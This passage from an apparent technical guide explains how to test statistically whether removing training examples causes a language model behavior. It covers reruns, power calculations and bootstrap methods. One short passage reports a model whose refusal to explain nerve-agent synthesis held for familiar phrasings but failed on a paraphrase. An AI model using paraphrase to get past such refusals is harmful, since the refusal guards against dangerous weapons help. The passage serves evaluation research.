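The replies must also cover different prompts. A hundred replies to one question establish the rate only for that question, and a model can be steady on most prompts and erratic on a few. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four finished models with 7 to 12 billion weights, 20 times each. The study did not retrain the models, and its random seeds controlled how they chose their words. Depending on the model, the replies to 18 to 28 percent of the requests changed at least once between refusing, partly answering and fully answering.

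The changes were concentrated in borderline cases. For 89 percent of one model's requests involving copyrighted text, no type of answer made up at least 80 percent of the replies, while no request about self-harm was that unstable. An auditor who asks each question once could miss a behavior that appears only on the unstable ones. At temperature zero, which should make a model give the same reply each time, changes remained on 5 to 12 percent of requests. Larsen attributes these to GPU arithmetic and to inconsistent labeling by the model that judged the replies.

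A behavior that disappears on the auditor's usual prompts may survive on others, so some test prompts should be new. For example, *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish language model with 151 million weights whose developers repaired a weakness by adding their own test questions to the training data. The model then refused to explain how to make a nerve agent when asked in the familiar way, but answered a paraphrase that was not in the data.

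These precautions settle whether one model has the habit, but they don't narrow down q, the fraction of models trained without the nautical examples that have it. The reasoning behind the rule of three also applies to training runs, although the shortcut 3/n doesn't work when n = 1. If 95 percent of runs without those examples produced the habit, a single run would still lack it 5 percent of the time. One retrained model without the habit is therefore compatible, by the usual standard, with any q up to 0.95.

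### The comparisons a causal claim needs

A sound design trains several models in each of four groups, or arms.

Same-data reruns estimate p. Without them, a developer can't tell whether a better result reflects a real improvement or just a different seed. After releasing *ufakzeka-1*, its developers changed the training data and trained three models with different seeds. On a test of questions about the model's identity, these failed 46, 30 and 59 times, compared with 38 for the released model. If the developers had trained only one new model, the change would have looked like an improvement or a deterioration depending on the seed.

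**Targeted removal** retrains the model without the suspected examples to estimate q. The auditor should use the same software and settings as in the same-data reruns, since a difference in either could also change the habit.

**Random removal** tests whether deleting any 2,000 examples would have the same effect. The auditor should draw them from the 198,000 examples that are not nautical, because a draw from the whole set would include about 20 nautical ones. The drawn examples should also resemble the nautical ones in length and source, or the two deletions will differ in more than subject.

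Each random-removal run should remove a newly drawn set of examples. Lazic and colleagues illustrate why with animals that share a water bottle. If someone puts twice the intended dose in the bottle, it affects every animal in the cage the same way. Similarly, if five runs all omit the same 2,000 random examples and one of those examples happens to matter, all five results shift together.

Adding the removed examples back tests whether they can produce the behavior. Returning them to their original places recreates the full data, so training on it is another same-data rerun, though it can reveal an accident in the removal, such as a changed file format. Adding them to a different fine-tuning set that never produces the behavior is more informative. If the behavior then appears, the examples can cause it without the rest of the original data. If it doesn't, they may still be a cause but need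 something else from the original data.

Continuing to train the retrained model on the deleted examples alone takes less compute, but it is a weaker test. The model sees those examples last and in one block, which may give them more influence than they had when scattered among 200,000 others.

Together, the first three arms can distinguish between explanations that a single retrained model can't. The rates below are illustrative and assume enough runs to measure them well.

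| Same-data reruns | Random removal | Targeted removal | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 5% | The nautical examples promote the habit |
| 60% | 10% | 5% | Deleting almost any 2,000 examples disrupts the habit |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | The nautical examples don't change how often the habit appears |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | The original model was an unusual run |

Results can be mixed. If the behavior's rate is 60 percent with all the training data, 40 percent without 2,000 random examples, and 5 percent without the nautical ones, then losing 2,000 examples of any kind lowers the rate by 20 points, and losing the nautical ones lowers it by another 35.

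The auditor can also measure a behavior that the deletion shouldn't affect. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, the records deleted before retraining had no counterpart in the separate test set of reinforcement learning runs, yet skill on that set fell by 0.19 in one version of the model and rose by 0.12 in another. Removing overlapping records can't explain those changes, so other effects of retraining on slightly different data must have caused them.

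The auditor should decide which seeds go to which arm before any run starts, and whoever labels the replies shouldn't know which arm they came from. Of the animal studies that Lazic and colleagues examined, 42 percent did not report assigning animals at random and 87 percent did not report hiding the treatment from the people involved.

Data attribution researchers have carried out parts of this design on a large scale with small models. To test a new attribution method, *LoRIF* (2026) picked 50 training examples at random before calculating any scores. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one GPT-2 model on all the data and 50 others that each lacked one of the examples, for a total of 2,550 runs. Because they chose the examples in advance, they could not favor those that seemed influential. An auditor who already suspects certain examples can't choose at random, but can fix the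 list of examples and the definition of the behavior before retraining.

### When the behavior persists

If a retrained model still has the habit, the deleted examples weren't strictly necessary, because q can't be zero if even one run without them has the habit. But the examples may still have affected how likely the habit was.

If the examples are irrelevant, the habit persists in a model retrained without them with probability p. If they promote the habit, it persists with a smaller probability q. The likelihood ratio in favor of irrelevance is p/q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, one run in which the habit persists gives a ratio of 1.8, which is weak evidence, even though deleting examples that promote the habit this much would prevent it in 40 of every 100 future models. Persistence is stronger evidence against a claim of a large effect. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.05, the ratio is 12.

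A yes-or-no label can also hide a real change. If the habit falls from 30 percent of replies to 10 percent, it still counts as persisting under any threshold below 10 percent. The auditor should therefore report the rate in each model alongside the label.

More runs won't show whether the deleted examples can produce a habit if other examples in the data can produce it too. For instance, the assistant might have been able to learn "as the sailors say" from either the 2,000 nautical examples or 500 transcripts of sea shanties. Every run would then keep the habit unless both groups were deleted. If the habit persists across many runs, the deleted examples made no difference while the rest of the data was there, and the next step is to look for other data that could produce the habit.

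## How many reruns are needed?

For a behavior that a model either has or lacks, an auditor needs at least three same-data reruns and three runs without the suspected data. Even that is enough only if every run in one group shows the behavior and no run in the other does. To have a good chance of detecting a real effect, the auditor needs about 5 runs per group if 90 percent of full-data runs show the behavior, 10 if half do, and 21 if 30 percent do. For a behavior measured on a scale, such as a refusal rate, the number depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread between runs.

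### Behaviors that are present or absent

Suppose the auditor trains three new models on all 200,000 examples and three without the nautical ones. All three models in the first group produce the phrase "as the sailors say", and none in the second group do. If the deletion made no difference, any three of the six models would be equally likely to be the ones with the habit. There are 20 ways to choose three models out of six, and only one of them picks all three from the full-data group, so the probability of this split by chance is 1/20, or 0.05.

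This is Fisher's exact test, and 0.05 is its one-sided p-value, which counts only outcomes in the direction the auditor predicted. If all k full-data runs show the behavior and none of k removal runs does,

p-value = 1 / C(2k, k)

where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 2k. The p-value is 0.05 for three runs per arm, 0.014 for four and 0.004 for five. With two runs per arm, even a perfect result gives 1/6, so no outcome could reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. The discovery run doesn't count toward these numbers, because the auditor selected it for having the habit.

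In practice, often only some of the full-data runs show the behavior. If x of n full-data runs show it and none of n removal runs does, the p-value is C(n, x) / C(2n, x). Four out of five against none out of five gives 5/210, or 0.024, which still passes. Three out of five against none gives 10/120, or 0.083, which doesn't.

An auditor planning a study also needs to know its power, the probability that it will detect a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. Suppose half of full-data runs have the habit and no removal run does, so p = 0.5 and q = 0. With ten runs per arm, three full-data models with the habit would give a p-value of 120/1,140, or 0.105, and four would give 210/4,845, or 0.043, so the auditor needs at least four. The number of full-data runs with the habit follows the same distribution as the number of heads in ten coin flips. Of the 1,024 possible sequences,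 176 have three heads or fewer (1 + 10 + 45 + 120), so the chance of four or more is 848/1,024, or 83 percent. With nine runs per arm, the auditor would still need four, and the chance would fall to 75 percent. Ten is therefore the smallest number of runs per arm that gives 80 percent power.

The same calculation for other occurrence rates, still with q = 0, gives:

| Occurrence rate on the full data, p | Runs needed per arm | Full-data runs that must show the behavior | Power |
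|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 4 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 83% |
| 0.3 | 21 | 5 | 80% |

For a quirk that appears in 2 percent of runs, the auditor would need more than 300 runs per arm, which is a practical reason to find out early whether the behavior recurs at all.

Adding a run doesn't always increase power. At p = 0.9, three runs per arm have 73 percent power, but four have only 66 percent, because with either number the result is significant only if every full-data run shows the behavior. With five runs per arm, the result can still be significant if one full-data run doesn't show it.

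The table's run counts are too low if the behavior sometimes appears without the suspected data. In the running example, where 60 percent of full-data runs and 5 percent of removal runs have the habit, the auditor needs 11 runs per arm instead of 8. If removing the data only lowers the rate from 90 to 50 percent, the auditor needs about 20 runs per arm.

Fisher's test is somewhat stricter than necessary because it treats the total number of models with the habit as fixed, although the auditor fixes only the number of runs in each arm. Boschloo's test, a refinement from 1970, drops this assumption and has more power. For p = 0.9 and q = 0, it reaches 95 percent power with four runs per arm.

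To claim that the nautical content matters, the auditor needs the targeted-removal runs to differ significantly from both the same-data reruns and the random-removal controls. Requiring both results doesn't make a false claim more likely, so the threshold for each test can stay at 0.05, but it makes a true effect easier to miss. If p is 0.5 with the full data and after random removal, and zero after targeted removal, ten runs per arm would give both results only 69 percent of the time. Twelve runs per arm, or 36 in total, would raise that to 86 percent.

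### What a perfect result leaves open

A small p-value shows that the deletion made a difference, but not that it reliably prevents the behavior. If none of n removal runs has the habit, the highest rate that would still produce this outcome 5 percent of the time is

upper limit on q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This upper limit on p is 45 percent for five runs and 26 percent for ten. The rule of three, which works well for hundreds of replies, would give 60 and 30 percent, so the full formula is better for small numbers of runs. The same reasoning gives a lower limit on p when every full-data run has the habit.

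| Runs per arm | p-value | p is at least | q is at most | Probability of necessity is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 37% | 63% | no useful limit |
| 5 | 0.004 | 55% | 45% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.000005 | 74% | 26% | 65% |
| 20 | below 0.000001 | 86% | 14% | 84% |

Each limit on p or q has 95 percent confidence, so both hold together with about 90 percent confidence. The last column puts them into Tian and Pearl's formula, (p − q)/p, which gives a lower limit on the share of models with the habit that would not have had it without the examples.

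Comparing five runs against five can thus make chance an unlikely explanation but leave the size of the effect very uncertain. A developer who deletes the nautical examples on that evidence might still see the habit in nearly half of future models. The auditor would need 59 removal runs without a single occurrence to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate after deletion is below 5 percent. Finding out whether the examples contributed to the habit takes far fewer runs than guaranteeing that a dangerous behavior won't return.

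### Behaviors measured on a scale

When the behavior is a rate or a score, the auditor compares the average of the two arms. If individual runs have a standard deviation of σ and each arm has n runs, the standard error of the difference is σ × √(2/n). A two-sided test at the 0.05 level, which allows for a change in either direction, calls a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80 percent of studies to exceed that, the true difference, δ, has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

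n per arm ≈ 2 × 2.80² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

For a one-sided test, like the Fisher tests above, the constant is about 12.4.

Because the ratio of standard deviation to effect size is squared, small effects require many more runs. With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point effect takes 16 runs per arm, a 3-point effect takes 44, and a 2-point effect takes 99.

The standard deviation combines two kinds of noise:

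σ² = variance between runs + (variance between replies) / (replies per model)

In the refusal study by Chang and colleagues, single models differed from their recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points. To detect a 5-point change in the non-refusal rate, an auditor with similar models would need 8 runs per arm (15.7 × (3.44/5)² = 7.4, rounded up).

The formula slightly understates the number of runs needed because it assumes that the auditor knows σ. In practice, the auditor estimates σ from the same few runs, so the t-test requires a larger difference. Adding about one run per arm makes up for this. Eight runs per arm would give about 77 percent power here, and nine about 82 percent.

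Chang and colleagues break the 3.44 points down into standard deviations of 2.7 points for the base model, 2.1 for the post-training seed and only 0.15 for random variation among each model's 64,240 replies. That last figure implies a standard deviation of about 38 points for a single reply, which is enough to calculate what fewer replies would have cost:

| Replies per model | σ, in points | Runs per arm for a 5-point effect |
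|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Unlimited | 3.4 | 8 |

The calculation assumes that runs would vary as much on a smaller set of prompts as on the full one. Going from 100 to 1,000 replies nearly halves the number of runs needed. Beyond 1,000, even unlimited replies reduce that number by only one more run per arm. Too few replies can mislead, though. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, reports that one evaluation gave a different ranking when it was expanded from 36 samples to 500.

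Extra post-training runs reach a similar limit when the deletion affects pretraining. Chang and colleagues give the squared standard error of a recipe's average as

(base-model variance) / B + (post-training variance) / (B × P)

where B is the number of base models and P is the number of assistants trained from each. Four assistants from one base model leave a standard error of 2.93 points. Two assistants from two different base models leave less, 2.43, although there are half as many. To get the error down to 1 point would take 12 base models with one assistant each. With fewer than eight base models, no number of assistants would be enough.

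If the suspected examples are in the post-training data, the auditor can use the same base model for every run, which leaves only the 2.1 points of variation from the post-training seed. About four runs per arm would then be enough to detect a 5-point effect, though the conclusion would apply only to that base model.

### Large and small effects in practice

Some effects are large enough to detect with a few runs. *ReScraper* (2026), which presents a method for extracting and cleaning web pages, trained a 400-million-weight model with five seeds on its own pretraining text and with five on a competing collection called UltraX. On a combined benchmark score, the models trained on ReScraper's text averaged 0.1539 (standard deviation 0.0039), and those trained on UltraX averaged 0.1416 (standard deviation 0.0036). The difference was 3.3 times the typical standard deviation, so about three runs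 per dataset would have given 80 percent power.

The worst of the five runs on the new text also scored higher than the best of the five on UltraX. If the text made no difference, the new text would have all five of the highest scores with probability 1/252, as in Fisher's test. The auditor can use this argument for any graded behavior without assuming a particular distribution of scores.

A single experiment can contain both kinds of effect. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training a model on an artificial language before ordinary pretraining helps, and repeated one comparison with three seeds. The average score on downstream tasks rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the ordinary models' scores varied by only 0.5, so three seeds were enough to establish the gain. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points,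 and the ordinary models' scores on that test varied by 1.6. A range of 1.6 across three runs suggests a standard deviation of a little over 0.9. At that spread, confirming a half-point effect would take more than 50 runs per arm.

The formula works best when the runs form one group around an average. If they form two groups, as in the rule-learning and addition experiments described earlier, the auditor should set a cutoff between the groups and compare occurrence rates with Fisher's test. With only one group, a cutoff discards information. For a 5-point effect with a standard deviation of 3.44, classifying each model as high or low instead of using its score would roughly double the number of runs needed.

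### Estimating the spread before the test

The number of runs needed depends on the standard deviation across reruns, which the auditor usually doesn't know. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare same-data reruns to measuring one object twice to learn how precise a ruler is before using it to compare two objects. But a few reruns give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95 percent interval from their own three runs is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so a 5-point effect could require anywhere from 4 to 482 runs per arm.

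Researchers in reinforcement learning, where scores often vary widely between seeds, faced this problem earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016). The paper suggests using power analysis to choose the number of runs and doesn't recommend a fixed number.

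In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) estimate how the number of runs affects the chance of missing a real difference. They first compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm, which controlled a simulated running robot, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). They then compared two different versions of an algorithm. Five runs of each suggested a difference of 1,382 points, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Based on those figures, a study would have a 51 percent chance of missing a difference of that size with five runs per version, and a 19 percent chance with ten. They ran ten of each, and the difference was significant.

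Colas and colleagues make several recommendations that carry over to retraining tests:

- Use Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two arms. It doesn't assume that both arms vary equally, which matters because a deletion can change the spread as well as the average.
- Run at least 20 pilot runs to estimate the spread. With five, the estimate is too low on average and can be far too low. In their example, an estimate 40 percent below the true value would lead a researcher to choose 7 runs per arm when the study needs 17.
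- Choose more runs than the formula gives, and a significance threshold below 0.05, because the test's assumptions may not hold.

With only 7 runs in that example, the researcher would have about an even chance of missing the effect. Twenty pilot runs give a much better estimate of the standard deviation, but the true value could still be 46 percent higher, which would double the number of runs needed.

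Twenty pilot runs would be too expensive for most language models, though they are practical for a simulated robot. The reasoning behind the recommendation still applies, and an auditor who can't afford a pilot can use a standard deviation estimated from a similar training recipe and behavior. The auditor should then repeat the calculation with a standard deviation 50% larger, which multiplies the number of runs needed by 2.25.

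### Allowing for seeds and test questions together

A t-test on the runs' average scores accounts for variation between runs but treats the test prompts as fixed. If the auditor wants to draw conclusions about prompts in general, the choice of prompts is a second source of random variation. Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both sources.

A bootstrap estimates how much a result might have varied by drawing new samples from the data already collected. The Multi-Bootstrap starts with a table that has one row for each test item and one column for each seed, and then works as follows:

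1. Draw as many seeds as there are in the table, at random and with replacement, so that some seeds appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw the test items in the same way, independently of the seeds.
3. Calculate the average result for the seeds and items drawn.
4. Repeat this, typically 1,000 times. The spread of the 1,000 averages estimates the uncertainty of the original one.

To compare two training procedures, the researcher calculates the difference between them in each redraw. The one-sided p-value is the share of redraws in which the difference goes in the wrong direction.

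Sellam and colleagues used this method to test counterfactual data augmentation, the pronoun swapping described earlier. They trained each of their 25 BERT models for another 50,000 steps on the altered text, then repeated the 60-occupation test of gender bias.

The scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before the extra training and from about 0.0 to 0.4 afterward. Because these ranges overlap, comparing one untreated model with one treated model from a different seed could have shown no improvement, or even a higher score after treatment. But each treated model shared a pretraining run with an untreated one, so Sellam and colleagues used the paired version of the method, in which each redraw uses the same seeds and occupations for both sets of models. A seed with a high score before treatment then counted equally in both averages, and much of its effect canceled out.

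The average bias fell by 0.162, from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). Accuracy fell by only 0.004, which was not significant (p = 0.21). This is good evidence that the altered text reduced the measured bias, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the pronoun swaps, because the treated models also received more training. A control with 50,000 extra steps on the original text would have separated the effect of the swaps from that of the extra training.

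Sellam and colleagues trained 25 models on the altered text from the start. These models had no counterparts among those treated later in training, so the researchers compared the two groups with the unpaired version of the method, which draws seeds separately for each group but uses the same occupations for both. This version assumes that the two groups' errors due to seeds are unrelated, so none of that error cancels out. The comparison was inconclusive, and more seeds alone might not have made it significant, because the p-value was still 0.053 when the method redrew only the occupations. The researchers would have needed more occupations to settle the matter, just as an auditor who already has thousands of replies needs more runs rather than more replies.

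The Multi-Bootstrap can mislead if its columns represent the wrong kind of run. Sellam and colleagues took two of their original models, seeds 0 and 1, which had the same pretraining data, and trained 25 classifiers on top of each. The average bias scores were 0.368 and 0.571, and the method gave a p-value of 0.009 for the difference. The test correctly found that these two models differed, and the gap of 0.203 was larger than the average effect of the altered text. But if someone had deleted data between the two pretraining runs, the same calculation would have seemed to prove that the deletion mattered. The columns have to represent runs of the stage that the deletion changed, which in this case is pretraining.

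The method also needs enough seeds. Colas and colleagues found that bootstrap tests on fewer than ten runs per group gave false positives about 10 percent of the time instead of 5, and they advise against using them with fewer than 20. For example, if five pairs of runs all change in the same direction, every redraw of those pairs will show an average change in that direction, so redrawing only the seeds gives a p-value of zero. But if each pair were equally likely to change in either direction, all five would change in the predicted direction 1 time in 32, which is a p-value of 0.03. The 25 seeds in the gender-bias experiment meet the 20-run minimum, but for an auditor with five, a t-test or the counting argument above would be better.

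### Starting from a stated prior

To calculate the probability that the data caused the behavior, the auditor has to say how plausible that claim was beforehand and what results each explanation predicts. A p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean that this probability is 95 percent.

One simple choice is to compare two explanations. Under the first, the deletion does nothing, and runs in both arms have the habit at the same unknown rate, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Under the second, the two arms have separate rates, p and q, each equally likely to be anywhere in that range. If all k full-data runs have the habit and none of k removal runs does, the probability of the result under each explanation is

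no effect: (k!)² / (2k + 1)!

separate rates: 1 / (k + 1)²

With three runs per arm, the probability of this result is 1/140 if the arms share one rate and 1/16 if their rates are separate, which is 8.75 times as high. The table shows how this changes the auditor's belief that the deletion made a difference, starting from two priors.

| Runs per arm | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
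|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 3 | 8.75 | 90% | 49% |
| 4 | 25.2 | 96% | 74% |
| 5 | 77 | 99% | 90% |

One new run per arm (first row) barely changes anything. With three runs per arm, Fisher's p-value is exactly 0.05, but an auditor who began with a 10 percent belief would still be undecided. That starting point is reasonable if the nautical examples were one of many leads from an attribution method with a mixed record. Five runs per arm would persuade both auditors.

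Readers may choose different priors from the auditor's. If the auditor reports the likelihood ratio, readers can combine it with their own starting beliefs. The assumption about the shared rate has a limited effect on that ratio. Even if the shared rate is exactly 50 percent, the value most favorable to the no-effect explanation, a perfect result is four times as probable under separate rates with three runs per arm, and 28 times as probable with five. The assumption about p and q also matters. An auditor who expects deletions to have small effects should give more weight to rates that are close together, which lowers the ratio.

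An advantage of this approach is that it can use existing evidence. If a developer has trained 20 earlier versions of the assistant on similar data and 18 had the habit, the prior for p should favor rates near 90 percent. But the auditor has to justify treating those versions as runs of the same recipe, since each may have had different data or settings.

### Many behaviors and many suspects

All these numbers are for an auditor who tests one deletion against one behavior, but auditors often measure dozens of behaviors after retraining and report the ones that changed. If the deletion did nothing, 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level would still have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, chance of producing at least one false positive. Testing the 32 cognitive biases that Itzhak and colleagues measured at the same level would produce up to 1.6 false positives on average.

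The standard remedy, which Colas and colleagues also recommend, is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests and an overall threshold of 0.05, each test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. The table shows how this raises the number of runs needed for a yes-or-no behavior. The last column assumes that half of the full-data runs show the behavior and none of the removal runs do.

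| Number of tests | Threshold for each | Fewest runs per arm that can pass | Runs per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 6 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 7 | 24 |

The required number of runs rises slowly because each extra run per arm multiplies the number of possible arrangements by nearly four. For graded behaviors, running 20 tests raises the constant in the formula from 15.7 to about 30, so detecting a 5-point change in the refusal example would take 15 runs per arm instead of 8.

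Testing many candidate datasets takes many more training runs than testing many behaviors. The auditor can measure 20 behaviors in the same models, so two arms of 19 runs each are enough, or 38 in total. But if the auditor suspects 20 groups of examples, each group needs its own removal arm. The same-data reruns can serve as the comparison for all of them, which makes 21 arms of 19 runs, or 399 in total. However, if the habit happens to appear unusually often in those shared reruns, every removal will look more effective than it is.

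The correction for multiple tests has to count every test the auditor ran, including those left out of the final report. If an auditor deletes 20 groups in turn, retrains each time, and writes up only the deletion that removed the habit, readers see one of the 20 tests. A Bayesian calculation also supports caution. Suppose exactly one of the 20 groups is responsible and the auditor has no reason to favor any of them. Each group then starts with a probability of 5 percent, and a perfect result with five runs per arm raises that to only 80 percent.

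## How can fewer full reruns suffice?

An auditor can do fewer full reruns by pairing seeds, repeating only part of training, using smaller models, or stopping once the results are clear. Most of these shortcuts also limit what the auditor can conclude. For example, retraining only the end of a run shows how late data affected that run, but not how it affects runs of the same recipe in general.

### What a rerun costs

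The ten 7-billion-weight pretraining runs in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) each used 256 A100 GPUs for about 60 hours, or 15,300 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, roughly the rate implied by Ettinger and colleagues' estimate for their 32-billion-weight model, one run costs about $31,000. Three arms of ten runs each would cost more than $900,000. The same design would cost over $80 million for the 32-billion-weight model.

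Testing models on fewer questions saves almost no compute and can make more training runs necessary. Madaan and colleagues used 28 GPU-hours to test one model on 13 benchmarks, about 0.2 percent of the compute used to train it. One published method replaces a benchmark with 100 representative questions. On HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions about how everyday scenes continue, this raised the typical standard deviation across the ten runs from 0.21 to 2.06 points. By the earlier formula, detecting the same difference would take almost 100 times as many runs.

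### Paired seeds

With paired seeds, the auditor uses each seed twice, once with the full data and once without the suspected examples, and averages the differences. If single runs have variance σ² in both arms and there are n pairs,

variance of the average difference = 2σ²(1 − r) / n

Here r is the correlation across seeds between the two scores in a pair. When r is positive, pairing cancels part of the noise, as it did when Sellam and colleagues compared bias in the same models before and after extra training. When r is zero, pairing doesn't reduce the noise, and when r is negative, it makes the estimate noisier.

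In the refusal example, where single models had a standard deviation of 3.44 points, detecting a 5-point change took about 8 runs per arm. With r = 0.5, it would take about 4. With r = 0.9, the formula gives a single pair, but the auditor would still need several to estimate how much the differences vary.

Whether r is well above zero depends on what the paired runs share. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, reusing a pretraining seed barely made models more alike, so pairing separate pretraining runs by seed will probably save few reruns. Fine-tuning runs from the same base model are better candidates, especially if the remaining examples keep their places in the training order. But the auditor still has to estimate r from the pairs, because Chang and colleagues measured whether two models failed on the same prompts, while r measures whether two scores rise and fall together across seeds.

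Pairing runs has little downside. If the correlation r between paired runs turns out to be zero, the estimate is as precise as without pairing, though a paired t-test on five pairs requires a difference of 2.78 standard errors for significance at the 5% level, instead of 2.31 for an unpaired test.

Pairing helps less with yes-or-no behaviors. The usual exact test, McNemar's, counts only the pairs whose two models differ. Five such pairs, all in the predicted direction, give a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or 0.03, while four give 0.06. In the running example, 60 percent of full-data runs and 5 percent of removal runs have the habit. In the best case for pairing, where the deletion never creates the habit, the auditor would still need 11 pairs for 80 percent power, the same number per arm as without pairing. If the rate fell from 90 to 50 percent instead, the best case would be 16 pairs, compared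 with about 20 unpaired runs per arm.

### Removing one example or many

*LoRIF* used closely paired runs in its leave-one-out test. For each seed, the full-data run and the 50 runs that each lacked one example had the same starting weights and the same batches, except that the missing example's batch shrank from eight examples to seven. The researchers also switched off dropout and made the GPU arithmetic repeatable. Because all 50 deletions shared one full-data run per seed, the test needed 2,550 runs, about half of the 5,000 that separate controls would have needed.

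The researchers then averaged each example's effect over the 50 seeds and compared it with the effect their attribution method predicted. The average rank correlation was 0.40, versus 0.36 for an older method. Conditions were favorable because the training set had only 1,024 sequences, so each example was about 0.1 percent of the data. The paper doesn't give the correlation between paired runs, so we can't tell how many seeds the pairing saved.

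Mlodozeniec and colleagues blame noise for the poor results of attribution methods in retraining tests that remove one example. Earlier researchers had concluded from such results that the methods can't predict the effect of the removal. But a method could predict well how the distribution of models changes and still match the retrained models poorly, because there were too few of them to reveal so small a change.

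Large groups of examples take fewer runs to test. If every example shifts a score by the same amount and the shifts add up, deleting ten examples has ten times the effect of deleting one, while the noise stays about the same. The number of runs needed then falls by a factor of 100. However, the auditor can't draw conclusions about individual examples, because a group can matter even if most of its examples have no effect.

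*LoRIF* also includes group deletions from a larger training set of 232,585 text blocks. For each of ten test passages, the researchers deleted the blocks that their method ranked most or least helpful for predicting the passage, then retrained with three paired seeds. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text worse.

| Blocks deleted | Change in perplexity, most helpful blocks deleted | Change in perplexity, least helpful blocks deleted |
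|---|---|---|
| 128 (0.06%) | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Deleting blocks also shortened training, so these changes don't come only from the content of the blocks. The experiment had no arm that removed blocks at random, which would have shown how much the shorter training contributed by itself. But deletions of the same size shorten training equally, so the 3.5-point gap between the two kinds of 1 percent deletion must come from which blocks were missing.

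Deleting 25 percent of the blocks removed 454 times as many blocks as the smallest deletion but did only 15 times as much harm, as one would expect if the ranking put the most influential blocks first. The effect of a large deletion therefore can't establish how much a small part of it matters. Scaling down the result of the 25 percent deletion would have predicted a change of 0.03 for the smallest deletion, about a thirtieth of the real one.

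Testing several doses of removal would reveal that pattern, but it doesn't make an effect easier to detect. Suppose an auditor has 12 runs and the behavior changes in proportion to the dose. Six runs with no nautical examples deleted and six with all of them deleted give the most precise estimate of the slope. Spreading the runs evenly over four doses increases the variance by 80 percent, so the auditor would need about 22 runs to get the same precision.

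Intermediate doses are worth running when the auditor wants to know how much data a developer has to remove. The auditor can delete 2,000 examples in every run and vary how many are nautical, for instance 0, 667, 1,333 or 2,000, drawing the rest at random from the other data. Every run then has the same amount of training. The lowest dose is the random-removal control, and the highest is the targeted removal.

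### Correcting validation scores for noise

Researchers validating attribution methods need even more retraining than an auditor testing one suspicion. In the usual test, the linear datamodeling score, they train models on many random subsets, often each containing half the data. They then measure how closely a method's predicted ranking of the subsets matches the ranking by actual results. Vary and colleagues trained 28,000 small models for their three main tasks.

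Training noise makes a good method look worse in this test. If λ is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and each result is an average over R seeds, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The formula applies to ordinary correlations, and Vary and colleagues convert the result to the rank correlations that the score uses. For their image classifier, λ was 3.43. With five seeds per subset, the denominator is √(1 + 3.43/5), or 1.30, so a true correlation of 0.60 would be measured as 0.46. Training on more subsets wouldn't close this gap, because each subset's result would still contain the same amount of noise.

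| Task | λ | Share of the true correlation left with 1 seed | With 5 seeds | With 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 3.43 | 48% | 77% | 92% |
| BERT, question answering | 0.19 | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 85% | 96% | 99% |

Vary and colleagues estimate the noise variance and subtract it instead of averaging the noise away. Two models trained on the same subset differ only because of noise, so their differences give the noise variance. Dividing this by R, the number of seeds per subset, and subtracting the result from the variance of the subset averages leaves the variance due to the data, which is used to calculate the true correlation. Two seeds per subset are enough. The researchers can also add back the right amount of noise to reproduce the conventional five-seed score. This took two to five times fewer retrained models than the conventional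 method at the same accuracy. By their error bounds, halving the error takes about eight times as many models without the correction and four times as many with it.

The GPT-2 figure is not fully comparable with the other two because that experiment used the same seeds for every subset. If a seed raises the results on all subsets equally, the increase cancels out in a correlation, and Vary and colleagues removed it before estimating the noise. The 0.39 therefore excludes seed effects that are the same for every subset.

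These ratios also come from deleting half the data. If effects add up and the noise stays the same, random deletions of 1 percent would produce about 25 times less variance between subsets. BERT's ratio of 0.19 would then rise to nearly 5, which is worse than the image classifier's.

An auditor with one causal claim can't use this correction to replace reruns. The correction works on correlations because noise pulls them toward zero, and it can undo that known error. Noise makes a difference between two averages uncertain without biasing it, so subtracting an estimate of the noise doesn't make the difference more certain. The correction helps the auditor indirectly, because it reduces the number of reruns needed to find out which attribution methods to trust when they point to the nautical examples.

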